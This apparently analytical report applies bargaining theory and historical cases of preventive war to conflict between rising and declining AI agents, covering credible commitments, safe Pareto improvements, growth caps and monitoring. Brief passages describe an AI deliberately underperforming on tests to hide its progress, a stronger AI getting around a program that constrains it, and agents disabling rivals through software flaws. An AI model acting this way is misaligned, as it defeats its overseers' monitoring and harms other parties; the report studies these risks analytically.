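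The promise also has to survive changes to R. R's developer may weaken it by accident while retraining R for an unrelated purpose, or replace R with a successor that never made it. Suppose again that R promises D 0.7, and that in each round there is some chance that the promise lapses for good. D attacks if this chance is above 7.8 percent when D makes the later offers, or above 2.7 percent when R makes the demands. With δ at 0.99, these limits fall to 1.2 and 0.46 percent, because a more patient D cares more about distant rounds, when the promise is likely to have lapsed.

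If a round lasts a month, R's developer replaces R once a year on average, and half of the replacements drop the promise, then the risk of losing the promise is about 4 percent per round. Only the first of the four limits is above that. A short, generous promise would be safer, since a guarantee of the whole prize for four rounds has to last only those four rounds.

R could also keep the rule outside the part of itself that changes, for example in a separate program that controls access to the shared machines. Retraining R would not change this program. But a much more capable R might find a way around a program written when R was weaker, and D would have to anticipate this before seeing what the stronger R could do.

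### Promises that come too late

In their work on when advanced AI systems would fight each other, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni think that such systems might become much better than people at making credible promises. They give three reasons this still might not prevent conflict: strategic pressure early on, destructive abilities that arrive before the ability to commit, and limits on computation.

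The order in which the abilities arrive matters when power is shifting. R has to bind itself in the first round, because one round later D could expect only 4.8 from an attack, and R would have little to fear and no reason to give up its new strength. If a way to make binding promises is discovered only after the shift, R will not use it for D's benefit. D can foresee this, so it has no reason to wait for such a discovery.

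There is some reason to expect AI agents to gain destructive abilities before they can credibly commit to restraint. Claude Mythos Preview could already find software flaws by itself in April 2026. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the degree of transparency and conditional commitment that their scheme requires. An agent can disable a rival by finding one exploitable flaw, but to prove its restraint it has to rule out every way it might later break its word.

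Limits on computation affect D most because D has to predict how R will behave once R is more capable than D is now. Running a rival's program in full takes as much computing power as the rival uses, and two programs that run each other may have to do so many times. D could ask R to use a simpler rule that is easier to check, but a simpler rule would probably leave more loopholes.

Pressure to commit before thinking longer could lead agents to make bad commitments. *The Commitment Races problem*, an online post, describes this pressure as constant, because others are watching how the agents reason and responding to what they see.

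### When both agents commit to too much

An agent that can bind itself to restraint can also bind itself to a demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of the same resource. If each takes a while to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they find out that their demands are incompatible.

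The same could happen to R and D in the one-round model, where both would accept any split that gave R between 0.24 and 0.44. Suppose R binds itself to accept no less than 0.40, and D binds itself to accept no less than 0.72. Each agent would have accepted the other's demand had it not bound itself, but the two demands add up to 1.12. So the agents fight, and R gets 0.24 while D gets 0.56. Without the power to commit, they might well have settled.

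Each agent could add a clause that lowers its demand if the two agents clash. But according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, an agent might leave the clause out because it expects the other to exploit the clause by demanding more. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues does not solve this problem, since it shows that a wide range of settlements is attainable but does not determine which one the agents should choose.

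Commitments have a similar double effect on preventive attacks. If R's chance of winning rises by only 0.2, D can avoid having to attack by committing to fight later if it is offered a share of less than 0.6. But if R has meanwhile bound itself to demand 0.5, the two commitments lead to the fight D was trying to prevent.

DiGiovanni's June 2026 post *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes the moves open to two such agents. Before time T, each agent can make binding commitments about how it will bargain, open or close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. T is the first moment when each agent knows the single program the other has committed to. After T, the programs make demands, and the agents either split the resource or do whatever their programs prescribe if they fail to agree, which may be to fight.

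An agent might close its channels to show a rival that an early, aggressive commitment would not influence it. DiGiovanni considers this risky because the rival may try the same.

The model also allows partial commitments, which might suit R better. R could commit early to a limit on what it and its successors will take, and agree on the exact limit with D later. This would ease the pressure to decide everything at once, but D would have little reason to hold back unless they agreed on the exact limit before R grew strong.

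DiGiovanni allows for agents that fail to reach an equilibrium, have inaccurate beliefs about each other, and change in ability over time. He assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that the agents have no private information. He expects these two simplifications to make little difference to which measures against AI conflict are most promising. They matter more for preventive conflict, because the main question there is whether D can believe R.

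### Limiting the damage

Agents that cannot always avoid conflict may still be able to make it less destructive. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls a change in how agents bargain a *safe Pareto improvement* if it leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The agents would reduce the damage from conflict but bargain as if it were still as destructive as before. They would not have to agree on a fair division.

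One way to do this is with a surrogate goal. Suppose R might threaten to destroy D's archive. D could modify itself to treat a threat against some worthless file as seriously as a threat against the archive, and make the file slightly easier to threaten, so that R would threaten the file instead. If D refused to give in, R would delete the file and the archive would survive. The Effective Altruism Foundation lists several obstacles. R has to believe that D will respond as though the file mattered. D should also be neither more nor less likely to give in than before. Finally, D might be tempted to protect the file with a second surrogate, and the second with a third, giving up more resources each time.

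Another way is a renegotiation program. It makes the same demands as before, but if the demands clash and the other agent has a program of the same type, it proposes a less destructive alternative to the fight. If both propose the same alternative, they take it. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents choosing the values of a common successor demand 50 and 80 percent. Without renegotiation, one of them would end the clash by setting off a doomsday device. With it, both still try to take over, but neither uses the device.

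When their demands clash at 0.40 and 0.72, R and D could hold a lottery with the same odds instead of fighting. R would then get 0.3 on average instead of 0.24, and D would get 0.7 instead of 0.56.

This would not remove D's reason to act before R grows. If the draw were for permanent possession of the prize, D could expect 14 from holding the draw in the first round and at most 9.36 from waiting, so it would insist on an early draw instead of attacking. That would be much better than a war, and R could expect 6 instead of 4.8. But if R lost the draw, it would have nothing, and one round later it would have a 0.7 chance of winning a real fight. D could rely on the draw only if R could bind itself to accept the result after it became strong, and in that case R could have promised D a fair share from the start.

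Agents also might not agree to such arrangements. An agent may demand more once it knows that a clash will be less damaging, and its rival may refuse to take part for that reason. The Center on Long-Term Risk has not settled on either of its two candidate tests for whether taking part encourages higher demands. It cites a 2024 result in which each agent prefers to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything the others demanded. The proof relies on assumptions about what the agents believe and can verify, which the Center wants to relax or understand better.

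Timing matters here too, because surrogate goals arguably work only if the agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. Developers could also rule them out by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a developer that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed the people who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal.

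Nearly all of this work consists of proofs and proposals. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention one attempt to use reinforcement learning to train agents with programs like Oesterheld's, but they leave open how to implement their own more complex program in a learning system. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. It reports, from what it calls anecdotal experience so far, that these models are mostly poor at reasoning about such improvements, even with a lot of explanation.

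## Can a rising agent avoid attack by limiting or sharing its growth?

So far, this report has treated R's growth as given. But somebody decides whether to start a larger training run or buy more chips. A power shift that a side chooses in this way is called an *endogenous power shift*. If R controls its growth, it can choose to grow less. D may find that easier to believe than a promise of good terms, because a weaker R would ask for less whatever it had promised.

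In the main example, R's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.3 to 0.7, so D attacks and R's expected payoff is 4.8. R can prevent the attack by limiting its growth. If D makes the later offers, R can let its chance of winning rise to at most 0.58, and it gets 8.8. If R makes the later demands, it has to stop at 0.33, but it still gets 8.8 because it keeps the surplus. In that case, it could also get 8.8 without growing at all, by taking 0.44 of the prize in every round.

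Fearon (1995) noted that a rising state could gain by handing over or limiting the sources of its new strength. He saw an example in the old diplomatic practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) describes a case from 1769, when Russian victories over Turkey alarmed Austria. Russia sought to make up for Austria's loss of relative power, and in 1772 the powers partitioned Poland. This kept the peace between them at the expense of Poland, which was too weak to object. AI agents might also compensate each other with computing power that belonged to a third party.

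### Bargaining over power itself

Chadefaux formalized the idea in a model where two states bargain over territory and military resources in two rounds. Each state's share of the resources after the first round determines its chance of winning a war in the second. Both states know everything relevant, and a proposal can cover the territory and the resources together. Under these assumptions, war never happens in equilibrium, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been, because the rising state can give up enough of its future strength to make waiting worthwhile for the other. Chadefaux concludes that a shift in power between two states cannot by itself explain war, and that something must also stop them from trading power.

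Some kinds of strength, such as morale, training and knowledge, cannot be handed over. Chadefaux thinks this is less of an obstacle than it seems, because these qualities win wars only in combination with material resources. A state with unusually good soldiers could therefore reassure its neighbours by keeping a smaller army.

R could do something similar. It may be unable to convince D that it has forgotten a better algorithm, but it can give up computing power. Suppose strength is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of an agent's algorithms, and that R starts with 30 percent of the computing power and D with 70 percent. If R's algorithms become 5.4 times as efficient while D's stay the same, R's chance of winning rises to 0.7. R could lower it to 0.58 by giving D a third of R's computing power. To lower it to 0.33, R would have to give up nearly three quarters.

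This works only if material resources are necessary, and in software they may not be. An agent that knows of one serious flaw in D's machines might need very little computing power to exploit it. A transfer also helps only temporarily if R's algorithms keep improving. If their advantage over D's doubled every eight months, R would have to halve its computing power relative to D's every eight months to keep p constant. Chadefaux sees the same difficulty between states. Scrapping ships does not slow the economy that built them, and he doubts that China would hold back its economic growth to reassure its neighbours.

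R could share the algorithm instead. If D's algorithms also became 5.4 times as efficient, R's chance would return to 0.3 without either agent losing any machines. Another advantage is that R cannot easily take a method back once D understands it.

Both approaches become harder when there are more than two agents. Chadefaux shows that a state may prefer war with one rival if the concessions needed to satisfy it would leave the state too weak against another. Suppose R faces D and a third agent, E, which is as strong as D, and R's growth would give it a 0.7 chance of beating either. If R weakens itself until its chance against D is 0.58, its chance against E also falls to 0.58. If R instead shares just enough with D to lower its chance against D to 0.58, it keeps its 0.7 chance against E, but D's chance of beating E rises from 0.5 to 0.63. E now faces a decline relative to D, and it would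 attack D if it expected D to make demands later. Sharing with every agent would avoid this, but it would also give R's methods to the agent most likely to misuse them.

R may also not be free to make the trade. After the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi signed a naval agreement in 1930, an assassin tried to kill him. Chadefaux notes that many in the army and on the political right saw the agreement as treason. An AI agent's computing power normally belongs to its developer, which would have its own reasons for keeping it.

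### When the prize is also a source of power

Chadefaux's result assumes that what states want is separate from what they fight with, but computing power is both. It might seem that D should never concede any computing power, because one concession would lead to another until D had none left.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that this reasoning is only half right. In his model, two states bargain repeatedly over territory. In each round, one proposes a division and the other accepts it or fights, and the odds of winning depend on how much territory each held in the previous round. One concession often leads to another, but the states never go to war if neither likes gambling, the territory is perfectly divisible, and small changes in territory cause only small changes in the odds. A small concession reduces the weaker side's future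 power, but it also gives that side another round of peaceful use of what remains. The side making the demands can always choose one small enough that the other prefers accepting it to fighting.

Peace may still leave D much worse off over time. Suppose that R's chance of winning equals its share of the computing power, starting at 0.3, and that R makes the demands. If a fight destroys a fifth of the prize and δ is 0.95, D's share shrinks by about 1.2 percent per round. D would lose half of what it had in 56 rounds, and it would never do better by fighting.

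How far the concessions go depends on how strongly extra resources affect the odds of winning. Fearon found that if the effect is weak, the concessions stop at a stable division, almost regardless of where the parties began. If it is strong, the side that starts out ahead can gradually eliminate or nearly eliminate the other. If the odds in the example instead followed the square root of the ratio between the two agents' computing power, R's demands would stop when it held about two thirds, and D would keep the rest permanently. Measures that make defence easier could therefore help protect D's share as well as preserve peace.

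War becomes possible when a single concession makes the odds jump. The standard example is a mountain pass or a river crossing that gives whoever holds it a sudden military advantage. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can lead to war if the states are patient enough, which would be a troubling result because rivers and mountains are common. As Powell pointed out, though, it depends on treating the cost of fighting as fixed. If fighting permanently destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the side that has to concede also makes the offers, war between very patient parties requires a jump of at least

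d/(1 − d)

This is the same threshold given earlier for a shift in power, and it is 0.25 when d is 0.2. D would fight rather than give R a data centre that raised R's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.6, but would hand it over if it raised R's chance only to 0.5. However, Powell found that when the dissatisfied side makes the demands, even a small jump can lead patient parties to fight, because the side that concedes has no share of the surplus to offset its loss.

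A jump matters only if R is dissatisfied. If R already has as much as it could expect from fighting, D can keep the data centre.

Computing power probably affects p smoothly most of the time. If p equals R's share of computing power, a single transfer would have to include a quarter of the total to raise p by 0.25, and the agents could spread a transfer that large over many rounds. Exceptions include administrative control of the machines and a cluster just large enough to train a much better model, since a slightly smaller cluster might be of little use for that. Chadefaux gives a state's first nuclear weapon as an example of such a discontinuity, and adds that a concession that can't be finely adjusted may also be too large, so that the side making it then has reason to fear the other.

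Feedback from AI research could make even small concessions unacceptable to D, with or without a jump. In Fearon's model, the odds depend only on what each side held in the previous round. A modest grant of computing power might instead let R's research speed itself up, and p could eventually rise far out of proportion to the grant. D would have to judge each small concession by all its possible later effects, and Fearon's proof would no longer guarantee that an acceptable one existed.

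Fearon also assumes that both sides care equally about the future. Chadefaux drops this assumption and finds that war can occur even when the odds change smoothly, if R is less patient than D and the odds depend strongly enough on how territory is divided. D wants a large share now to protect its later position, but an impatient R does not want to wait for its reward. An agent that expects its developer to replace it soon is therefore less dangerous as D and more dangerous as R.

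### Growth that D can see

If R can choose whether to grow, the threat of attack may deter it. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises an argument that he and Alexandre Debs made about states. They argue that economic growth rarely shifts power both far and fast, and that most large, rapid shifts come from military investment. If rivals could see every such investment perfectly, a state would know that a large one would get it attacked, so it would not invest and there would be no war. Preventive war over a deliberate shift in power can therefore happen only if rivals are unsure whether a state has invested.

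Applying this to R and D reverses an earlier conclusion. If R will grow regardless, a better forecast does not reassure D and may even cause the attack. But better information can prevent an attack when R chooses whether to grow, because it affects that choice.

In the main example, suppose that D makes the offers and that R can invest 1, a full round's worth of the prize, to raise its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7 in the next round. If D sees R invest, D attacks and R ends up with 3.8. R would get 4.8 by not investing, so it doesn't invest, and D gets 15.2.

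Now suppose that D can't see whether R has invested. If D never attacked, R would invest, because it could get 9.88 by doing so. If D were certain that R had invested, D would attack, and R would have wasted its investment. If D always attacked, R would not invest, and D would have had no reason to attack. In the only equilibrium, R invests with probability 0.66 and D attacks with probability 0.84. About a third of D's attacks then hit an agent that was not growing. Debs and Monteiro also allow for preventive wars that are mistaken in this sense. D's reasoning would still be sound, since it would know how often it was attacking an R that had not invested.

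War becomes more likely when growing in secret lowers R's payoff by less. If investing lowers it by only 0.5, D has to attack with probability 0.92 to keep R from investing every time. D also needs much less suspicion to attack if R makes the later demands. D then gets 11.2 from peace even if R isn't growing, which is no more than it would get by fighting, so any chance that R is growing makes attacking the better choice for D.

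R gets 4.8 on average whether its growth is visible or hidden, while D gets 15.2 when it can see that growth and only 11.2 when it can't. So R has little reason to allow inspection unless D compensates it, which D could do with part of the 4.0 it gains from seeing R's growth. For the threat of attack to deter secret growth, D must be likely enough to detect it in time. The table shows how likely, depending on what R would receive for not growing.

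| Cost to R of investing | R gets 0.24 per round | R gets 0.30 per round | R gets 0.35 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 72% | 56% |
| 1 | 84% | 64% | 48% |
| 3 | 51% | 32% | 16% |

D prefers any of these arrangements to war, since it keeps 13 even after giving R 0.35 per round. It also has a reason to keep giving R this amount, because R could start to grow in any later round. So monitoring does not need to be perfect, and generous terms can partly replace it. Combining imperfect monitoring with generous terms seems more achievable than full transparency. All these figures assume, however, that D never raises a false alarm.

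Deterrence makes false alarms a serious problem. If the threat of attack keeps R from growing, almost every alarm will be false, and D will know this. But if D stops responding to alarms, R has a reason to grow again. D might do better to demand a closer inspection first, if R's growth is slow enough to leave time for one.

### How much of an AI agent's growth is visible?

D could probably see R's developer build a large data centre, which takes land, electricity and many chips, but it would be harder to see what the chips were being used for. The same machines can answer customers' questions one week and train R's successor the next, and a better algorithm might improve R without new hardware. R could also hide its progress by deliberately doing badly on tests. To prove that it was not improving, R would have to account for all its computing power, including any that D did not know about.

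Algorithmic progress also fits Debs and Monteiro's argument badly because deterrence requires a period when the investment is visible but has not yet shifted power, such as the years a warship spends under construction. A research idea may seem unimportant until it works, and R may not know in advance which of its projects will shift power. D would then be trying to deter ordinary research, much of which R's developer would have commercial reasons to do anyway.

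D's threat to destroy R also has to deter whoever decides how fast R grows. If a developer decides, the threat works only to the extent that losing R would hurt the developer. The developer might also fear that a third company would overtake it if R stopped growing. It might then accept the risk of an attack, even if it fully expected D to attempt one.

For these reasons, growth that an AI agent chooses will often look to D much like growth that would happen anyway. Computing power is the most likely exception, because it grows slowly and its growth is hard to hide.

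### Caps, shared access and monitoring

A cap works only if it limits something that tracks power, violations can be detected, and the other side can respond to them soon enough. Chadefaux's historical examples concern navies, which meet these conditions unusually well because ships take years to build and crews need long training. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept France's fleet at two thirds the size of Britain's, without a treaty, to avoid provoking an attack. In 1922 the United States, which was on course to overtake the Royal Navy, agreed to limits that involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

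A cap on R's computing power would not stop its algorithms from improving. Cunningham and colleagues report that the algorithms used in the largest training runs became 2.5 times as efficient each year. If R's algorithms improved at that rate and D's did not improve, R's chance of winning would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 in about 22 months with no new chips. The cap would have to tighten as R's algorithms improved, and somebody would have to measure that improvement.

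D could enforce the cap itself by threatening to attack if R broke it, but only while D could still expect to gain by attacking. If R's chance of winning is about to reach 0.7, the threat stops being credible once that chance passes about 0.41, because D would then rather accept a poor settlement than fight. If the ratio of R's strength to D's doubles every eight months, R gets from 0.3 to 0.41 in a little under six months. If the ratio doubles every month, D has about three weeks to detect the violation, confirm it, and act. Chip suppliers and data-centre operators might be better enforcers, since they could refuse to provide more machines without destroying anything, but they would have to act together and give up sales.

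Shared access is easier for R's developer to accept because R can keep growing. The nearest historical model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, Germany and other countries founded in 1951. It put their coal and steel industries, both essential to war, under a common High Authority. Chadefaux argues that the Community let Germany's economy grow while making sure that this growth would not upset the balance with France, whereas the Treaty of Versailles had held Germany's economy back. The High Authority could impose fines but had no physical means of enforcing them. The arrangement was valuable because it gave early warning, since the rules were so precise that a lasting violation could only be deliberate.

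For AI agents, a comparable arrangement might place a large data centre under joint management, or require R to pass on each new model and method to D. D would need copies to run on its own machines, because R could cut off remote access just when D needed it. D would also need enough computing power to use them. Sharing would still require monitoring, because D would need to know whether R was keeping its best methods to itself.

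Monitored growth requires an inspector that can see R's training without revealing R's weaknesses to D. A secure box was attractive for checking binding promises in code for the same reasons. If D did the inspecting, it would learn R's methods, and monitoring would turn into sharing. A neutral data-centre operator could report only how much computing each training run used. Such reports would reveal a large new run but might miss a better algorithm.

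An authority powerful enough to stop R from growing could also hold R to a promise about how to divide the prize, so the agents would not need to limit growth. Caps, sharing and monitoring are most useful when both agents trust an inspector but no authority can force them to comply. R then stays within its limits because D threatens to attack, and that threat works only as long as D would learn of a violation while it could still win.

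## Do people and states attack rising rivals as the theory predicts?

The threat of attack gives R a reason to limit its growth only if D would carry it out. The formulas show when D would gain by attacking, but people may miscalculate, or put off a fight and hope that things turn out well. Researchers have tested the theory in experiments with paid volunteers and against what states have done in the past.

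### Preventive war in the laboratory

Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, designed laboratory experiments to separate the effects of commitment problems and private information. The commitment problem sharply increased the rate of conflict, while private information made no significant difference.

This partly supports Powell's view that missing information is not enough to explain war. Quek compared conflict with and without private information while power was shifting. If D already has a reason to fight because of what it expects to lose later, uncertainty about the present may add little to the risk of conflict. Private information could still matter a great deal between parties whose relative power is stable.

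Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* tested the prediction that patience makes an attack more likely. In the experiment, 72 students played Fearon's game in pairs, with instructions that didn't mention war. In each round, R offered D a share of a prize worth 1. If D rejected the offer, a computer drew a winner, who kept the whole prize in every later round, and both players lost 0.2. As in the main example, R's chance of winning the draw rose from 0.3 in the first round to 0.7 in the second. After each round, the game continued with probability δ, which acts as a discount factor. Half the students played with δ at 0.3 and half with δ at 0.7. Each student played against 11 anonymous opponents, then repeated the whole series.

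With δ at 0.7, D should reject any first offer, because rejecting is worth 2.13 on average, while accepting even the entire prize is worth only 1.56. The prediction would hold even if D, rather than R, made the later offers, since peace would then be worth at most 1.84. With δ at 0.3, R should offer 0.73 in the first round and D should accept. The table shows how often the students rejected first-round offers.

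| Offers | Series | Rejected at δ = 0.3 | Rejected at δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | First | 55% | 54% |
| All | Second | 51% | 63% |
| 0.7 or more | First | 24% | 43% |
| 0.7 or more | Second | 35% | 61% |

The theory predicts a difference of 100 percentage points, but with all offers included the difference was at best 12 points, and even that could have been chance (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test). Part of the reason is that R offered too little. At δ = 0.3, the average offer in the second series was only 0.63, and D does better to reject anything below 0.73, so many of the rejections were sensible. Comparing only the generous offers is fairer, and the gap between them is large and unlikely to be chance.

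The students also kept the peace more often than they should have. At δ = 0.7 they accepted 39 percent of the generous offers in the second series, although each acceptance cost them at least 57 cents on average at Tingley's rate of a dollar per point. Some people apparently do not look far enough ahead to anticipate the bad bargain, or do not like to fight over it.

Experience brought behaviour closer to the theory. Tingley also had students from a game theory course play, some before a lecture on repeated games and some after. Those who had heard the lecture were 9 percent more likely to reject a first offer, but the 95 percent interval runs from −5 to 25, so the lecture may have had no effect. If the trend is real, AI agents that reason more carefully than students would fight more often in this situation, though they might also be better at finding ways out of it. Tingley's players could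 not bargain over the odds themselves, and he left the question of whether talking would have helped to later work.

No published experiment appears to have tested how language-model agents respond to announced future shifts in power of different sizes. Tingley's game would be easy to adapt for this. With his costs and δ at 0.7, R can still make an acceptable offer if its chance of winning will rise to 0.4, but not if it will rise to 0.5. An experimenter could look for a jump in rejections between those values. The experimenter would need to disguise the game, because a language model may have been trained on Fearon's work and could repeat his answer without being inclined to act on it.

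### Expected power and the start of wars

Testing the theory on real wars is harder because D reacts to how powerful it expects R to become, and nobody records that expectation. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) uses a statistical model's forecasts of states' future power in place of leaders' expectations. When a state's forecast chance of winning a future war against another state went up, the other state became more likely to start a war against it.

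This is close to a direct test because the model forecasts p rather than wealth or the number of weapons. But leaders may not have expected what the model forecasts. The data also leave out any rising state that saw the danger and held back its own growth. If the threat of attack often makes states hold back, the wars that occurred understate how much shifts in power matter.

Where R starts from may also matter. Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, found that when states expected a shift in power because a rival was pursuing nuclear weapons, the risk of conflict was greatest if a dominant state faced one that was still weak but rising. Many scholars have instead thought war most likely when a rising state draws level with the leading one.

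Powell's condition depends on the size of the rise and hardly at all on the starting point. Schub adds that the costs of war vary with the initial balance of power, and that near-certainty of winning is attractive in itself. The costs alone can produce his result. Suppose R's chance of winning will rise by 0.25 and δ is 0.95. If that chance starts at 0.4 and a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize, D keeps the peace, provided it makes the later offers. If the chance starts at 0.05 and defeating R would destroy only a twentieth of the prize, D attacks. By this reasoning, an AI agent with a large lead might be more dangerous to a promising newcomer than to its nearest competitor.

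### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A nuclear programme is the closest historical parallel to the sudden jump in the model. It takes years, other states can often see it coming, and success changes what a state can demand. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states that had no nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars already under way for other reasons. For example, British commandos and Allied bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power station in the 1980s. These wartime attacks are evidence that states care about a rival's future strength, but not that they will start a war over it.

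Attacks that states planned and then dropped are about as instructive. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme with tactical nuclear weapons or saboteurs from Taiwan. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and then called it off.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, looked for patterns in all the attacks on nuclear programs, and serious plans to attack them, between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to attack, or seriously consider it, if they had fought the other state before, if the other state was highly autocratic, and if the two had divergent foreign-policy interests. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation seemed to make little difference.

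Fuhrmann's own cases appear to contradict the last finding. The United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences, and Indian officials feared that other countries would condemn a raid on Kahuta. The conflict may arise because the study counts attacks and serious plans together, so a state that planned an attack but did not carry it out counts the same as one that did. Such consequences could strongly affect whether a state carries out an attack even if they have little effect on whether it considers one.

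The other findings fit the theory less well. In Fearon's model, D attacks because of what R will be able to demand, whatever R's character. Yet Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, and Fuhrmann argues that this was partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. Nobody thought of bombing Britain's programme in the early 1950s to protect American influence. The model can account for this if friendly states have little to fight over, so that the possible gains are small compared with the losses from a war. But these cases also suggest that it matters who is rising, and that governments do not treat a shift in power as a threat in itself.

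The timing of attacks fits the theory better. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a state that can only partly observe a rival's nuclear programme. Unless the two states reach a deal, the observer waits until the bomb seems imminent and then attacks. This is the same delay as in the earlier example of a jump after ten quiet rounds. Because its information is incomplete, the observer may act too late, or may attack a programme that was not close to success, as Debs and Monteiro's theory also allows.

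In separate work, Bas and Coe find that states can agree to stop a programme early or late in its development, but not in between. A late deal has to be more generous, although it is also backed by a stronger threat, an immediate attack instead of sanctions. A state that expects a generous offer later will turn down a modest one now. R might likewise refuse to limit its growth until it was nearly strong enough to be safe, which would leave D very little time to act if the talks failed.

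### Israel and Iraq, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. France had supplied it for peaceful purposes and it was subject to international inspection, but Israeli leaders thought it would lead to a bomb. Much of this case fits the model. Israel was far stronger than Iraq in 1981 and expected to lose much of that advantage. Israel had raised the idea of a joint attack with Iran as early as 1977, and it struck while a raid on one building could still set the programme back. Ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian died, and no war followed.

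The motive fits the theory less well. Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, said that Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and that Israel would then have been lost. He was describing an attack, whereas D in Fearon's account fears a bad bargain. A leader who has just bombed another country will naturally give the most alarming reason, and Israel may also have worried about what a nuclear Iraq could demand. But Fuhrmann and Kreps found, in an earlier version of their study, that attacks were more likely when governments thought the other state might use its weapons or turn aggressive. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence that expected shifts in power can provoke attacks than that states attack because they fear worse bargains later.

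The raid also differed from a fight in the model because Iraq survived it. Suppose that D could carry out a raid that delayed R's growth by ten rounds, and that in each round R gets what it could secure by fighting. If R's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.3 to 0.7, a successful raid is worth about 2.4 rounds of the whole prize to D. If the chance is about to rise by only 0.1, the raid is still worth about 0.6. Powell's condition would rule out a war over a shift that small, but D would gain from a raid if it lost less than 0.6 in carrying it out. When limited strikes are possible, some kind of attack is therefore rational in many situations where an all-out fight would not be.

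D may have to keep repeating its attacks. According to Fuhrmann, people still dispute how much the raid achieved beyond destroying the reactor. In its 1991 war with Iraq, the United States bombed many nuclear sites but missed others because it did not know they existed or where they were.

### Japan and the United States, 1941

In 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years and bought most of its oil from the United States. Congress had voted in July 1940 to enlarge the American navy by about 70 percent, with ships that would take years to build. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, which in practice ended the oil sales. Japan had roughly two years of oil in reserve. Its naval chief of staff, Nagano Osami, compared the country to a patient who would slowly get worse without a dangerous operation.

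Japanese leaders hoped to seize the oil fields of South-East Asia, win some early battles and negotiate a peace. They did not expect to conquer the United States, so "winning" here means getting an acceptable settlement by force. Suppose, using invented odds, that they put their chance of winning at 0.3 in 1941 and 0.05 a few years later, so that the chance for R, the United States, rises from 0.7 to 0.95. If a fight destroys a fifth of the prize and δ is 0.95, an attack is worth 4.8 to Japan. Peace is worth up to 5.56 if Japan makes the later offers, but at most 1.76 if the United States makes them. The example shows how a state could rationally start a war that it will probably lose. In November 1941 the American terms included withdrawal from China and Indochina, so Japan had good reason to think that the United States would make the later demands.

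American behaviour is harder to explain. In the model, R makes large concessions while it is still weak, but the United States cut off Japan's oil before most of its own new ships were ready. It may have thought that Japan would back down, in which case the war was partly due to misjudgment. Or it may have been unwilling to gain time through concessions that would harm China. The United States also caused part of the shift in power by choosing to impose the embargo, and it could have reversed that part.

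Japan was also not a single decision-maker. Its army had great influence in the government and would not accept a retreat from China. In this it resembles the faction in Powell's case that fights because it would lose power under peace. The shift in power was clearly a large part of Japan's reasoning, but the two-party model leaves out much of the reason the two sides reached no settlement.

### Rising powers that nobody attacked

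The American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century, and Britain did not fight to prevent it. It accepted arbitration over Venezuela's border with British Guiana, gave up its claim to a share in any Central American canal, and later agreed to naval equality in a 1922 treaty. A war would have put Canada at risk and left Britain fewer ships to face Germany, and most of what the Americans wanted lay in their own hemisphere, where Britain could tolerate losing influence.

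All this is compatible with the theory. In Powell's model, D doesn't attack if war is costly enough, no matter how much R will grow. Limited American demands would have had the same effect as a bounded goal for R. Britain also had to worry about a third party, which gave it a reason to save its strength.

High costs seem to have protected other rising states too. Some members of the American elite called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but the United States never carried them out. In 1994 it prepared to risk war over North Korea's nuclear programme, but settled instead under the Agreed Framework. That deal did not last, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. D fears this kind of failure, but by the model's logic it came too late for D to do much about it.

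In most of the peaceful cases, a war would have been terribly destructive, the rising state wanted little that its rival needed, or the potential attacker doubted that it could succeed. AI agents might lack these restraints, so the peaceful cases do not necessarily show that preventive war is rare or that the danger to AI agents is small. But a theory that can explain every peaceful case afterwards by saying that war would have been too destructive is hard to test. Bell and Johnson's result is valuable partly because it does not depend on such explanations.

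### From states to AI agents

Tingley's players faced one opponent at a time, while states have many, and bystanders often decide whether an attack goes ahead. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union asked the United States for help in attacking a South African nuclear plant, got no encouragement, and did not attack. AI agents would also have to consider bystanders, but an agent that could copy itself would depend less on persuading others, because its copies would be partners that wanted much the same thing.

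Domestic politics applies least directly to AI agents. An agent has no voters or generals, so it could act on its calculations more consistently than Japan's government did. It would lack both the hesitation that sometimes stops a democracy from attacking and the factions that sometimes push a country into war. But its developer may be able to overrule it, and its copies may disagree.

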